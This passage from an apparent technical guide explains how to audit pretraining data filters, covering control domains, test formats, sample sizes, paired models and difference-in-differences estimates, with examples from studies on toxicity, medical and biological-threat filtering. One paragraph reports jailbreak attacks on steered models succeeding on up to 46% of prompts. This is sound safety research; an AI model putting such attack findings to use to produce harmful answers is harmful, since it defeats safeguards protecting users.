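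The auditor can check that the two sets of questions are equally difficult by giving both to several other models. Suppose those models average 61% on sexual health, the excluded domain, and 60% on dentistry, the control, while the audited model scores 52% and 59%. The audited model is 9 points behind on sexual health and 1 point behind on dentistry, a gap of 8 points. The true gap could be larger, because the other models may have had similar filters. To show that the filter caused the gap, the developers would need to compare models trained alike except for the filter.

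Two controls are helpful, one close to the excluded domain and one far from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied a filter for text related to biological threats. Their near control was school and college biology, and their far control was 53 subjects outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of the near control because those subjects overlapped with what the filter was meant to remove. An auditor can check for such overlap by looking up the control's removal rate in the log.

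### Five kinds of test

A model can lose one ability in a domain and keep another, so the auditor should use several kinds of test. The table gives examples for sexual health advice.

| Test | Example | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | Predict the next token of unseen advice pages | Small changes in familiarity with the text | Whether the model can use what it learned |
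| Factual questions | How long after exposure is a test reliable? | Missing facts | Poor reasoning from those facts |
| Tasks | Summarise a clinic's leaflet | Failure in practical work | Which step failed |
| Recognition | Separate health questions from sexual harassment | Failure to tell similar texts apart | Ability to write about the subject |
| Generation | Answer a worried teenager | Wrong, vague or unsuitable answers | Gaps that the judge shares |

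Prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1, using natural logarithms, the typical probability has fallen by about 10%. Comparing models that split text into tokens differently requires loss per byte.

Loss is useful for small trial models. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for question tests to reveal anything about the filter. They instead compared those models by their loss on medical articles, with biology articles as the near control.

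But loss measures style as well as knowledge. A model that saw no forum posts in training will predict their slang and missing capitals badly, even if it knows all the facts in them. The auditor can reduce this problem by scoring only the tokens specific to the subject, such as drug names and doses. Rathi and Radford did something similar when they removed unrelated tokens from their test articles.

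A difference in loss can also reverse with scale. The 2026 paper *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of Common Crawl. It reports that the unfiltered version gave better results than every filtered one when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. A gap in a small trial model may therefore disappear or reverse in the released one.

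Recognition tests matter most when developers have removed abusive or sexual text, because they may still want the model to moderate a forum. A model that flags everything would catch all the abuse, so the test also needs harmless texts that look similar, such as a court report that quotes a threat. The auditor should report how much abuse the model caught and how many harmless texts it flagged.

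To test generation, Rathi and Radford asked common health questions and had another language model judge the answers on relevance, coherence and correctness. Separate scores are useful because a fluent, relevant answer can still give the wrong dose. As a control, they used similarly phrased general instructions, with the medical ones removed. The judge model may have gaps too, so people who know the domain should grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

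### Questions that a model can answer by guessing

Multiple-choice tests are popular because a program can mark them, but models can do well on them without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 questions related to biological threats, each with four options. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The researchers showed three language models the options without the questions. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. All three chose the right answer to 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. The researchers removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868.

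| Model | All questions | 405 removed questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weaker filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The strongly filtered model's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, which doesn't quite match the reported overall score. The larger problem is how to interpret the removed questions. The unfiltered model beat the strongly filtered one by 24 points on those questions, but by only 8.5 on the rest. If the removed questions required no knowledge of biology, a biology filter should have made little difference to the scores on them.

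One explanation is that a model can sometimes find the right option by recognising a true statement. One removed question asks what a certain enzyme does in influenza viruses, and the right option accurately describes how such viruses copy themselves. Someone who knew virology could pick it without seeing the question, and so could a guesser who chose the longest option. The procedure removes both kinds of success, so the remaining questions may understate the gap. It makes sense to report both sets, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

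They also made a fill-in version, often called a cloze test, in which the model sees the question without the options. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. They excluded 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those whose answer is "both A and C", and kept 1,076.

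On the fill-in version, the unfiltered model scored 36.34% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.28%, down from Llama's 72.43% on the full multiple-choice test. The fill-in version prevents a model from comparing the options, but it may penalise a correct answer with unusual wording. It still offers only four candidates, so blind guessing would score 25%.

If a model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, the share it can answer is (score − 25%) ÷ 75%. A score of 43.20% then means that it can answer about 24% of the questions, and 34.68% means about 13%. The 8.5-point difference in scores would correspond to a difference of about 11 points in the share it can answer.

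Marking programs can also give undeserved credit. Li and colleagues found that the program for their table benchmark turned each answer into a list and counted the brackets and quotation marks as words. A wrong one-word answer therefore shared four of its five "words" with the right one and would have earned 0.8 out of 1. They fixed the program before using it. An auditor can catch such errors by running the program on a few obviously wrong answers.

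### Closed-book and open-book tests

In a closed-book test, the model has to answer from what it learned in training. In an open-book test, the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. Comparing the results helps separate missing facts from other failures.

| Closed-book | Open-book | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The model lacks the facts but can understand a text about them |
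| Low | Low | The model can't follow the text or the format, or it refuses |
| High | High | There is no gap in these facts |
| High | Low | The passage distracts the model, or the question is faulty |

O'Brien and colleagues built a test of this kind from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question for each abstract, with one correct answer that an expert would know without the paper. They told it which letter should be correct and asked it to keep the options similar in length, without making the correct answer the longest. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

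The paper describes the questions as hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. But Claude was instructed to write challenging questions that would need deep understanding and solid background knowledge even with the source paper open. If a model had failed the open-book version, it could have been because the questions were too hard. Before using such a test, the auditor should give some of the questions and passages to people outside the field.

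A model may also pass an open-book test by choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage. One check is to change the fact in the passage, say from 14 days to 19, and see whether the answer changes with it. Another is to supply an unrelated passage of the same length, which shows how much the longer prompt alone affects the score.

### Refusals and unfamiliar formats

A model can refuse questions it could answer correctly, especially on subjects that developers consider sensitive. Suppose it refuses 40 out of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 45% of all questions or 75% of those it attempted, and neither figure shows how many of the 40 refused questions it could have answered. The auditor should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

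Developers can test the model before safety training, when it is much less likely to refuse. They can also compare the probabilities it assigns to candidate answers, as in the fill-in test, so that it doesn't have to write anything. An auditor who can only send prompts can reword the question, or ask a control question that sounds equally sensitive but belongs to a domain the filter didn't exclude.

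Filtering may change how often a model refuses. Rathi and Radford cite two studies in which removing harmful text from the training data made it harder to teach models to refuse correctly. In their own experiments with medical text, removing the relevant tokens, rather than whole documents, made refusal training work better. A difference in refusals between a filtered and an unfiltered model could therefore come from the filter, and the auditor should investigate it.

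A filter can also remove examples of a test's format. If most of the multiple-choice questions in the raw data were in medical exams, a model trained without those exams might do badly on any multiple-choice test. Scores on the control domain will show this if its questions have the same format.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered model scored lower because it was unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained terms from their biology blocklist. On the 868 remaining test questions, the unfiltered model improved from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered one from 33.87% to 35.83%. Both gained about 2 points and the gap stayed at nearly 10, so unfamiliarity with the format probably didn't cause it.

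Testing in several formats takes less work. In the extractor study, one tool had written tables as rows separated by spaces and another had used Markdown, a simple markup language, so each model might have done best on tables laid out like those in its training data. The model trained on spaced tables did do better with that layout, but it beat the others in all seven layouts, so familiarity doesn't fully explain its lead.

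### How many questions to ask

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a gap of 5 percentage points between two models that get about half the questions right. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the 5% significance level. If the two models answer different questions, the number needed for each is

**n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²**

where *p* is the accuracy, *d* is the gap, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, this gives about 1,570 questions per model.

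If both models answer the same questions, far fewer are enough, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and basing the error estimate on those differences. For questions marked right or wrong, the number needed depends on *D*, the share on which exactly one model is right:

**n = 7.85 × (D − d²) ÷ d²**

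The auditor needs about 620 shared questions if *D* is 20% and about 1,250 if it is 40%, so it is worth estimating *D* from a pilot of about 100 questions.

| Number of questions | Smallest detectable gap, separate questions | Smallest detectable gap, shared questions (*D* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 300 | 11 points | 7 points |
| 620 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points | 3 points |

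*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) names McNemar's test for analysing the results. The test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the unfiltered model alone is right on 78 questions and the filtered model alone is right on 46. The test divides the difference, 32, by the square root of the total, √124, which gives 2.9. This is above 1.96, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

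These numbers assume that the questions are independent. If an auditor writes five questions about each passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. For groups of *m* questions whose results have correlation *r*, the auditor should multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, 620 becomes about 1,120. Paraphrases of one question also need a correction for correlation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this correction by resampling whole questions when it estimates the standard error.

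Models often answer the same question differently each time, which adds noise to the score. Miller suggests averaging the scores of several answers to each question. In an example where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against making the model's answers less random just to reduce the noise, since this changes the behaviour under test.

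Comparing the gap in the excluded domain with the gap in the control roughly doubles the number of questions needed in each, to about 1,240, because both gaps are measured with error. Testing ten domains with a Bonferroni correction raises the number needed per domain from 620 to about 1,050. Developers often ignore such corrections. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing models, re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

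An auditor may be unable to write 620 good questions for a rare dialect or a small local subject. The auditor can still run a test with 100, but finding no significant gap would then be weak evidence that there isn't one. To claim that a gap is too small to matter, the auditor should decide before the test what size would matter and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. With 620 shared questions, *D* at 20% and equal scores, the interval runs from −3.5 to +3.5 points, which would rule out a 5-point gap. With 100 questions, it would run from about −9 to +9.

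## Showing that the filter caused the gap

A model that trails other models by 9 points on sexual health and by 1 point on dentistry probably has a gap, but a filter may not be the cause. The developers may have collected little text about sexual health in the first place, or later training may have taught the model to avoid the subject. The most direct way to find out is to train a second model without the filter.

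### Paired models

Paired models have the same architecture, number of training tokens and recipe, but the developers run the filter on only one model's training data. They run every other filter on both models' data, so the comparison measures the effect of the pages that only this filter removes. OpenAI has compared image models this way, and several research groups have done the same with text models.

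Keeping the number of tokens equal is easy if the pool of text is much larger than the training run. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets, choosing the tokens with its filter for one set of models and uniformly at random for the other.

Filtering shrinks the pool, so the filtered model has to train on the same text more than once. If a filter removes 40 billion tokens from a pool of 100 billion, a training run of 100 billion tokens goes through the remaining text 1.7 times. That is probably harmless, since earlier work cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that returns diminish only after about four passes. But in that paper's experiments, the strictest filter left 2.1% of a pool of 670 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat the filtered text about 700 times and the unfiltered text 15 times.

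When a model trains on the same text many times, almost any extra text can help. The same researchers added web pages with their words in random order to the 670 million tokens. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except in the mixture with eight times as much scrambled text as ordinary text. An unfiltered model could therefore beat a filtered one simply because it had more text to learn from.

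To help separate the two explanations, the developers can train a third model on data from which they have removed as many tokens as the filter did, but at random. This model has as much text as the filtered model and repeats it as often. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a similar control with small models trained on about as much text as a child encounters. Removing the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the total, made the model less biased and slightly worse at language tasks. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences caused the same drop in performance but a smaller fall in bias. The drop in performance therefore seems to have come from having less text, and much of the fall in bias from removing the toxic sentences.

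It is better to match the number of tokens than the number of sentences or documents. The C4 blocklist tended to remove long documents, so a control that dropped the same share of documents at random would have kept far too much text.

Using the same recipe for both models can also favour one of them. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a web corpus called DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. DCLM gave better results at one common learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate. An auditor who wants to explain a gap in a released model should keep the developers' recipe. If the question is whether to use the filter in future, tuning the recipe separately for each dataset makes more sense.

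### The difference estimate

Suppose the model without the filter scores 62% in the excluded domain and the model with it scores 48%. In the control domain, the scores are 70% and 69%. The estimated loss is

**(62 − 48) − (70 − 69) = 14 − 1 = 13 percentage points**

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Subtracting the change in the control domain removes anything that affects both domains equally, such as one model being slightly better overall. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) uses the same calculation to compare how two model designs respond to a change of training data, and notes that an effect of the new data cancels only if it is equal in both designs.

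*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which applies the method to memorisation during training, calls the key assumption "parallel trends". In an audit, it means that both domains' scores would have changed by the same amount if the filter had no specific effect on the excluded domain. This can fail if one domain is much easier than the other. A slightly weaker model might lose 3 points on a test where it scores 60% but only 1 point on a test where it scores 95%.

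The model with random removals gives a partial check. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Excluded domain | Control domain |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 70% |
| Random removal | 60% | 69% |
| Filter | 48% | 69% |

Random removal lowered scores by 2 points in the excluded domain and 1 in the control, so having less text accounts for about 1 of the 13 points. Compared with the random-removal model, the filtered model lost 12 points because of which text the filter removed.

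The auditor should report the change in each domain as well as the difference between the two changes. If the number of training tokens is fixed, a filtered model trains on more of the material the filter kept, so its control score may rise. If the excluded domain's score falls by 10 points and the control score rises by 3, the estimate is again 13 points, but the model is only 10 points worse in the excluded domain.

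If each domain has 620 questions, and one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point loss runs from about 8 to 18 points. This interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. Chance in training also affects the scores, because a random seed sets the model's starting values and usually the order of its training data. In the extractor study, three models trained on the same text differed by up to 1.9 points in their average scores.

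*Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (2022) explains that a difference between two trained systems does not show the average effect of the methods behind them, even if it is statistically significant on the test questions. Adding more questions can't solve this problem, so the developers need to train several pairs of systems with different seeds.

Suppose three pairs give losses of 10, 13 and 16 points. The average is 13 and the standard error is 1.7. With so few pairs, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from 5.5 to 20.5. Five pairs with the same spread would narrow it to between 9.3 and 16.7. These intervals don't account for chance in which questions the test includes, since every pair answers the same ones. To account for both sources of variation, the auditor can resample questions and training runs together.

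### Showing that the control domain was unharmed

Developers often want to claim that a filter removed one ability and left the others intact. They need an equivalence test to support this claim, because finding no significant fall in the control score isn't enough.

Before seeing the results, auditors choose a margin, the largest change in score they would accept as unimportant. They then run two tests, one for whether the data rule out a fall larger than the margin and one for whether they rule out a rise larger than the margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the scores are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin in both directions.

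With 620 questions and the models disagreeing on 20% as before, the interval for the 1-point fall runs from −4 to +2 points. If the margin is 2 points, the developers can't claim equivalence, even though the fall isn't significant. They would need about 5,500 questions to claim equivalence with the same 1-point fall. With 10,000 questions, the fall would be significant and the scores would still be equivalent, which would mean the filter did some harm to the control domain, but too little to matter by the developers' own standard.

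Variation between training runs matters here too. If three pairs gave control changes of 0, −1 and −2 points, the 90% interval would run from −2.7 to +0.7, which also fails. If the developers care only about harm, they need to check only the lower end of the interval, but that end fails in both examples.

The margin should depend on what the control domain is for. A 2-point fall might be acceptable in a trivia quiz and unacceptable in a test of drug doses. Averaging over many control domains makes the estimate more precise, but it can hide a serious loss in one of them.

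### Evidence from 28 models

The main historical evidence comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, in which Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. They varied the age of the data, its sources, and the strictness of two filters. One filter used toxicity scores from Perspective, and the other used a Google classifier that scored documents for their similarity to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Every model trained for the same number of steps.

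The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before each test, except the test of how often the models wrote toxic text. Fine-tuning gave the models labelled examples to learn from, so any loss of recognition found in this study persisted despite that training.

The table shows results for a version of C4 without its usual blocklist. The last three columns give the percentage change from an unfiltered model.

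| Text removed | Data kept | Recognising toxicity | Writing toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
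| Lowest quality, mildest filter | 91% | −0.1 | +7.3 | +2.5 |
| Lowest quality, medium filter | 73% | +1.2 | +11.1 | +1.2 |
| Lowest quality, strictest filter | 46% | +1.8 | +9.6 | +0.7 |
| Highest quality | 73% | −0.9 | +9.7 | −3.1 |

The strictest toxicity filter roughly halved the amount of toxic text the model wrote, but made the model worse at recognising it. Most of that loss came from two sets of deliberately tricky hate speech, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. The score on another test, ToxiGen, fell by only 0.9 points.

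The researchers trained each model only once, citing cost. Their tables contain two sets of scores for an unfiltered C4 model. The averages are almost the same, but the scores differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, and the researchers don't explain why. Small changes on one test are therefore weak evidence.

The pattern across thresholds is much stronger evidence. Recognition got worse at every step from no toxicity filter to the strictest. If the filter had no effect, six models would fall in that exact order by chance once in 720 times. In a repeat of the series on the Pile, a corpus from 22 sources, recognition again fell at every step, down to −2.7%.

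Longpre and colleagues didn't train a model on data with text removed at random, and they acknowledge that the loss in question answering might come from having less data. Having less data seems unlikely to be the main cause of the change in recognition, because the strictest quality filter removed more than half the data and recognition improved. The amount of text doesn't fully explain the changes in question answering either. Removing the lowest-quality 27% of the data raised those scores by 1.2%, while removing the highest-quality 27% lowered them by 3.1%.

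The paper's 2024 conference version gives the loss in question answering at the 0.5 threshold as 2.7% instead of 2.0%. This looks like a copying error, because two figures in the 0.5 row of its shortened table match the 0.3 row of the full table.

### Why removal counts don't predict the damage

Longpre and colleagues also measured features of the text itself, including its toxicity, readability and predicted quality, and found that these did not predict how a filter would affect the model. Quality filtering at the mildest setting improved scores on academic questions by 6.4% and on biomedical ones by 6.1%, even though the classifier rated academic and biomedical text among the lowest in quality. Books were rated high in quality, but scores on questions about books fell at every setting, by up to 6.7%. The result for books depends on a single benchmark.

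They also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. The last two columns are again percentage changes.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | All questions | Questions on the matching subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −6.2 (web) |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | Not tested |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | +2.2 |
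| Books | 7% | −2.7 | +1.0 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −1.3 |

Removing books lowered scores on these tests far more than removing code and mathematics, although the tests don't involve programming. An auditor who counted only the missing text would have ranked books well below code and mathematics. Removing the academic papers didn't hurt performance on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl lowered those scores by 5.9%. The researchers suspect that web pages and books cover much of the same material as the papers.

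An audit that counts removals but never tests a model can show whose writing is missing, which may matter in itself, but not that the model is worse in the affected domains. For example, "the filter removed 60% of pages about local history" shouldn't be reported as "the filter damaged the model's knowledge of local history". Counts are still useful for choosing what to test, but the Common Crawl result suggests that the auditor should also test some domains with low removal rates, because knowledge of those domains may depend on text that is listed under another subject in the log.

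Longpre and colleagues compared only a handful of broad categories, with one model each, so their result doesn't prove that prediction is impossible. Kim and colleagues' wording measure predicted how corpora would rank on some benchmarks. An auditor might use it to decide what to test first, but would still need to test the model.

### Training on toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied the toxicity question by adding toxic text instead of filtering it out. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25%. They trained two models with different seeds at each step. Recognition of toxic text improved as the share of 4chan posts rose, which supports the earlier finding.

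The models also wrote more toxic text until the researchers applied methods meant to reduce toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts.

| Method applied after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
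| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering changes the model's internal activity as it writes, along a direction associated with toxicity. The researchers think it works better after training on 4chan because the model learns a more distinct representation of toxicity. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity did identify toxic text slightly more accurately when 4chan made up 25% of the training data.

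The model trained without the toxic text tests as safer after pretraining but less safe after any of these methods is applied, although the difference after ordinary fine-tuning is small. An audit of a toxicity filter should therefore test the finished model as well as the pretrained one.

However, some of the benefit could come from the extra text or from informal conversation. The researchers held the C4 text constant, which meant no model lost clean data, but adding posts raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they had no model with an equal amount of text from a politer forum. They also tested the steered models against attacks designed to make them produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the C4 model and 38.5% for the one with 10% 4chan, a difference small enough to be chance if the two results are treated as independent samples.

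These results may not apply to other kinds of exclusion. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, such as facts about biological threats, but not tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. If they are right, evidence that some 4chan posts are useful doesn't help much in judging whether a model needs detailed text on pathogens.

The BabyLM result is also compatible with those of Li, Chen and colleagues. It shows that removing toxic sentences from pretraining data can make a small model less biased, but not how easily later training could have done the same.

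### When retraining is impossible

Few auditors can retrain a large model even once, let alone several times. Other kinds of evidence take fewer resources to gather, but each leaves an important question unanswered.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Small proxy models | The filter changes what a small model learns | How large the effect is in the released model, and sometimes its direction |
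| Graded exclusions | The loss grows as the filter gets stricter | Whether the cause is the type of text removed or the amount |
| Further training on excluded text | The model still had much to learn from such text | Why it hadn't learned it already |
| Comparison across domains | Which domains deserve a closer look | That the filter caused a low score |

**Small proxy models.** An auditor can train paired models at a fraction of the full size. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models usually predict how a change in training data will affect larger ones, even when the small models do no better than guessing on the task. The predictions were poor when the proxy was about 370 times smaller than the target. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that proxy would have about 190 million.

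Some effects appear only in larger models. Longpre and colleagues found that performance fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test data in their main models, but by only 0.08 in models with 20 million parameters. Rathi and Radford's medical filter also had a greater effect in larger models.

The direction of a filter's effect can also change with model size. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a model with 15 million parameters did better with four of the five filters than without any, and the researchers expected this to remain true however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on unfiltered data. These comparisons used average loss on general text, so they don't show whether a gap in one excluded domain would also reverse. Still, it is sensible to train proxies of at least three sizes and check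 whether the effect is growing, shrinking or heading towards zero.

Wang and colleagues suggest training proxies with a very low learning rate. In a simplified single training step, the change in test loss is approximately

**−η(v · g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)**

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), v is the gradient of the loss on the test text, and H describes how the test loss curves. The first term measures how well the training text matches the test text. Halving the learning rate halves this term but quarters the second one, so at very low rates the match between the texts largely determines which dataset does better.

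The researchers tested 23 datasets with a proxy model of 125 million parameters and a target model of 1 billion. At a usual learning rate, the two models ranked the datasets very differently. When the proxy's learning rate was at least 30 times lower, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. This is promising, but the target was only eight times larger than the proxy, and a ranking doesn't give the size of a gap. An auditor would also have to use test text from the excluded domain, because the researchers ranked datasets by the models' loss on the Pile as a whole.

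**Graded exclusions.** Instead of training three pairs at one threshold, an auditor can train six models at six thresholds. If performance declines steadily as the filter gets stricter, the decline is hard to explain by luck, as the Longpre results show. The six results also show whether most of the damage occurs at the strictest settings. Developers may already have suitable models from earlier versions of the filter, but only if little else changed between versions. A stricter filter leaves less text, so the auditor still needs at least one model trained on data with text removed at random.

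**Further training on excluded text.** The auditor can briefly train one copy of the released model on harmless text from the excluded domain, such as parish minutes, and another on the same amount of text from the control domain. Suppose the first copy improves from 48% to 57% on the excluded domain and the second improves from 69% to 71% on the control. The model evidently had more to learn from the parish minutes, but this would also happen if parish minutes were rare on the web and no filter had removed any.

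A small improvement is just as ambiguous, because brief further training may fail to close a real gap. When Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned models on task data from the right years, the disadvantage of pretraining on data from the wrong years remained.

**Comparison across domains.** The easiest approach is to plot each domain's removal rate against the model's score. If scores are lower where the filter removed more text, the filter may have caused the gap, or it may remove more text from domains that are hard anyway. Product listings, for instance, tend to be short and full of obscure facts, so the filter could remove them for their length while the obscure facts make the test difficult.

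*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) describes this problem using artificial languages. Researchers who select datasets that happen to have some property also tend to select particular kinds of language, which directly affect the score. To isolate the property's effect, they have to keep the language the same and change the dataset. An auditor therefore has to change how much text about product listings the model receives, which again requires paired models, even if the auditor can afford only small ones.

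## Auditing deliberate exclusions of specialist or hazardous knowledge

When developers exclude a subject on purpose, they intend the model to lack that knowledge, so an auditor has to find out whether it does, how far the gap extends, and what other knowledge the model lost as a result. Several research groups have trained paired models to study such exclusions.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities, but a fairly small model can learn some medicine. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and trained on educational web pages.

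O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter targeted biological threats, used models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of academic papers and question-answering examples.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the models' training data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that can be written as a string of letters, and the models learn by guessing hidden letters. The researchers, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Developers of biological models already use this kind of exclusion. For example, the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left a large set of viral proteins out of its training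 data.

In a filtering experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, Chen and colleagues used a classifier to find and remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford cite the experiment as evidence that filtering whole documents suppresses such knowledge, and Maiwald and colleagues as evidence that filtering leaves performance on other subjects largely intact. Other leading developers have said that they filter hazardous text, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result.

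### Deciding what the model should not know

An auditor can't judge whether a filter removed the right material without a definition of what it was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford defined medicine to include diagnoses, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not mental illness, public health, pregnancy or childcare. Filtering was therefore supposed to leave the model's knowledge of pregnancy intact. Their multiple-choice tests of retained knowledge covered biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects, and those averages could easily have hidden a loss specific to pregnancy. An auditor should write questions about topics on both sides of each boundary, such as morning sickness and heart disease.

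O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of hazardous knowledge from WMDP-Bio, the benchmark they used to test for it. They acknowledge that this avoids the hard problem of deciding what knowledge is acceptable. To build a blocklist, they had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers and then check each term, which left 6,178 terms. The papers came from a collection that includes those the benchmark's developers used to write its questions.

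The filter and the test share a source, so the filtered model might do worse on this benchmark than on equally sensitive questions from elsewhere. That would make the exclusion look more thorough than it is. To check, an auditor needs questions from specialists who have seen neither the blocklist nor the benchmark.

Maiwald and colleagues defined a series of exclusion tiers, each of which contains all the narrower ones.

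| Tier | Proteins it contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins, and close relatives from other organisms |
| 1 | All viral proteins |
| 2 | Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) |
| 3 | Proteins from viruses that infect humans |
| 4 | Proteins from viral pathogens of concern |
| 5 | Proteins from influenza A |

The researchers trained separate models, each without the proteins in one of tiers 0, 1, 2 and 3, though at the largest size they tried only the two broadest exclusions. They then tested the models on proteins that belong to one tier but not to the next narrower one. These tests show, for example, whether a filter for human viruses also affects predictions about plant viruses.

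Developers could test text filters with the same design. They could exclude all of medicine from one small model's training data, pharmacology from another's and opioid dosing from a third's, then test each model on all three subjects. If the narrowest filter removed the knowledge they were worried about, they would have little reason to use a broader one.

### Removing words instead of documents

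Besides removing whole documents, Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens. In one version, which they call loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the medical tokens in the input.

Medical text is scattered across the web, which is a good reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to a token classifier, about 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing them would discard a lot of unrelated text and leave medical passages in the remaining 82%.

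The researchers compared the two approaches in models with 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both approaches worsened a model's predictions of medical articles by the same amount, token filtering worsened its predictions of biology articles less.

At the largest model size, they expressed the effect as a "compute slowdown" by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. The unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's computation when the filtering removed documents, and less than one seven-thousandth when it replaced medical tokens with placeholders.

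The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less certain than it looks because it seems to require extending the trend line well below the smallest model in the series. Training computation for models of this kind grows roughly with the square of their size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. The other results still clearly show an advantage for token filtering.

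Token filtering also depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it does more damage to the abilities the developers want to keep. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so an auditor should check that the filter ran on the data for every stage of training.

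### How complete the gap is

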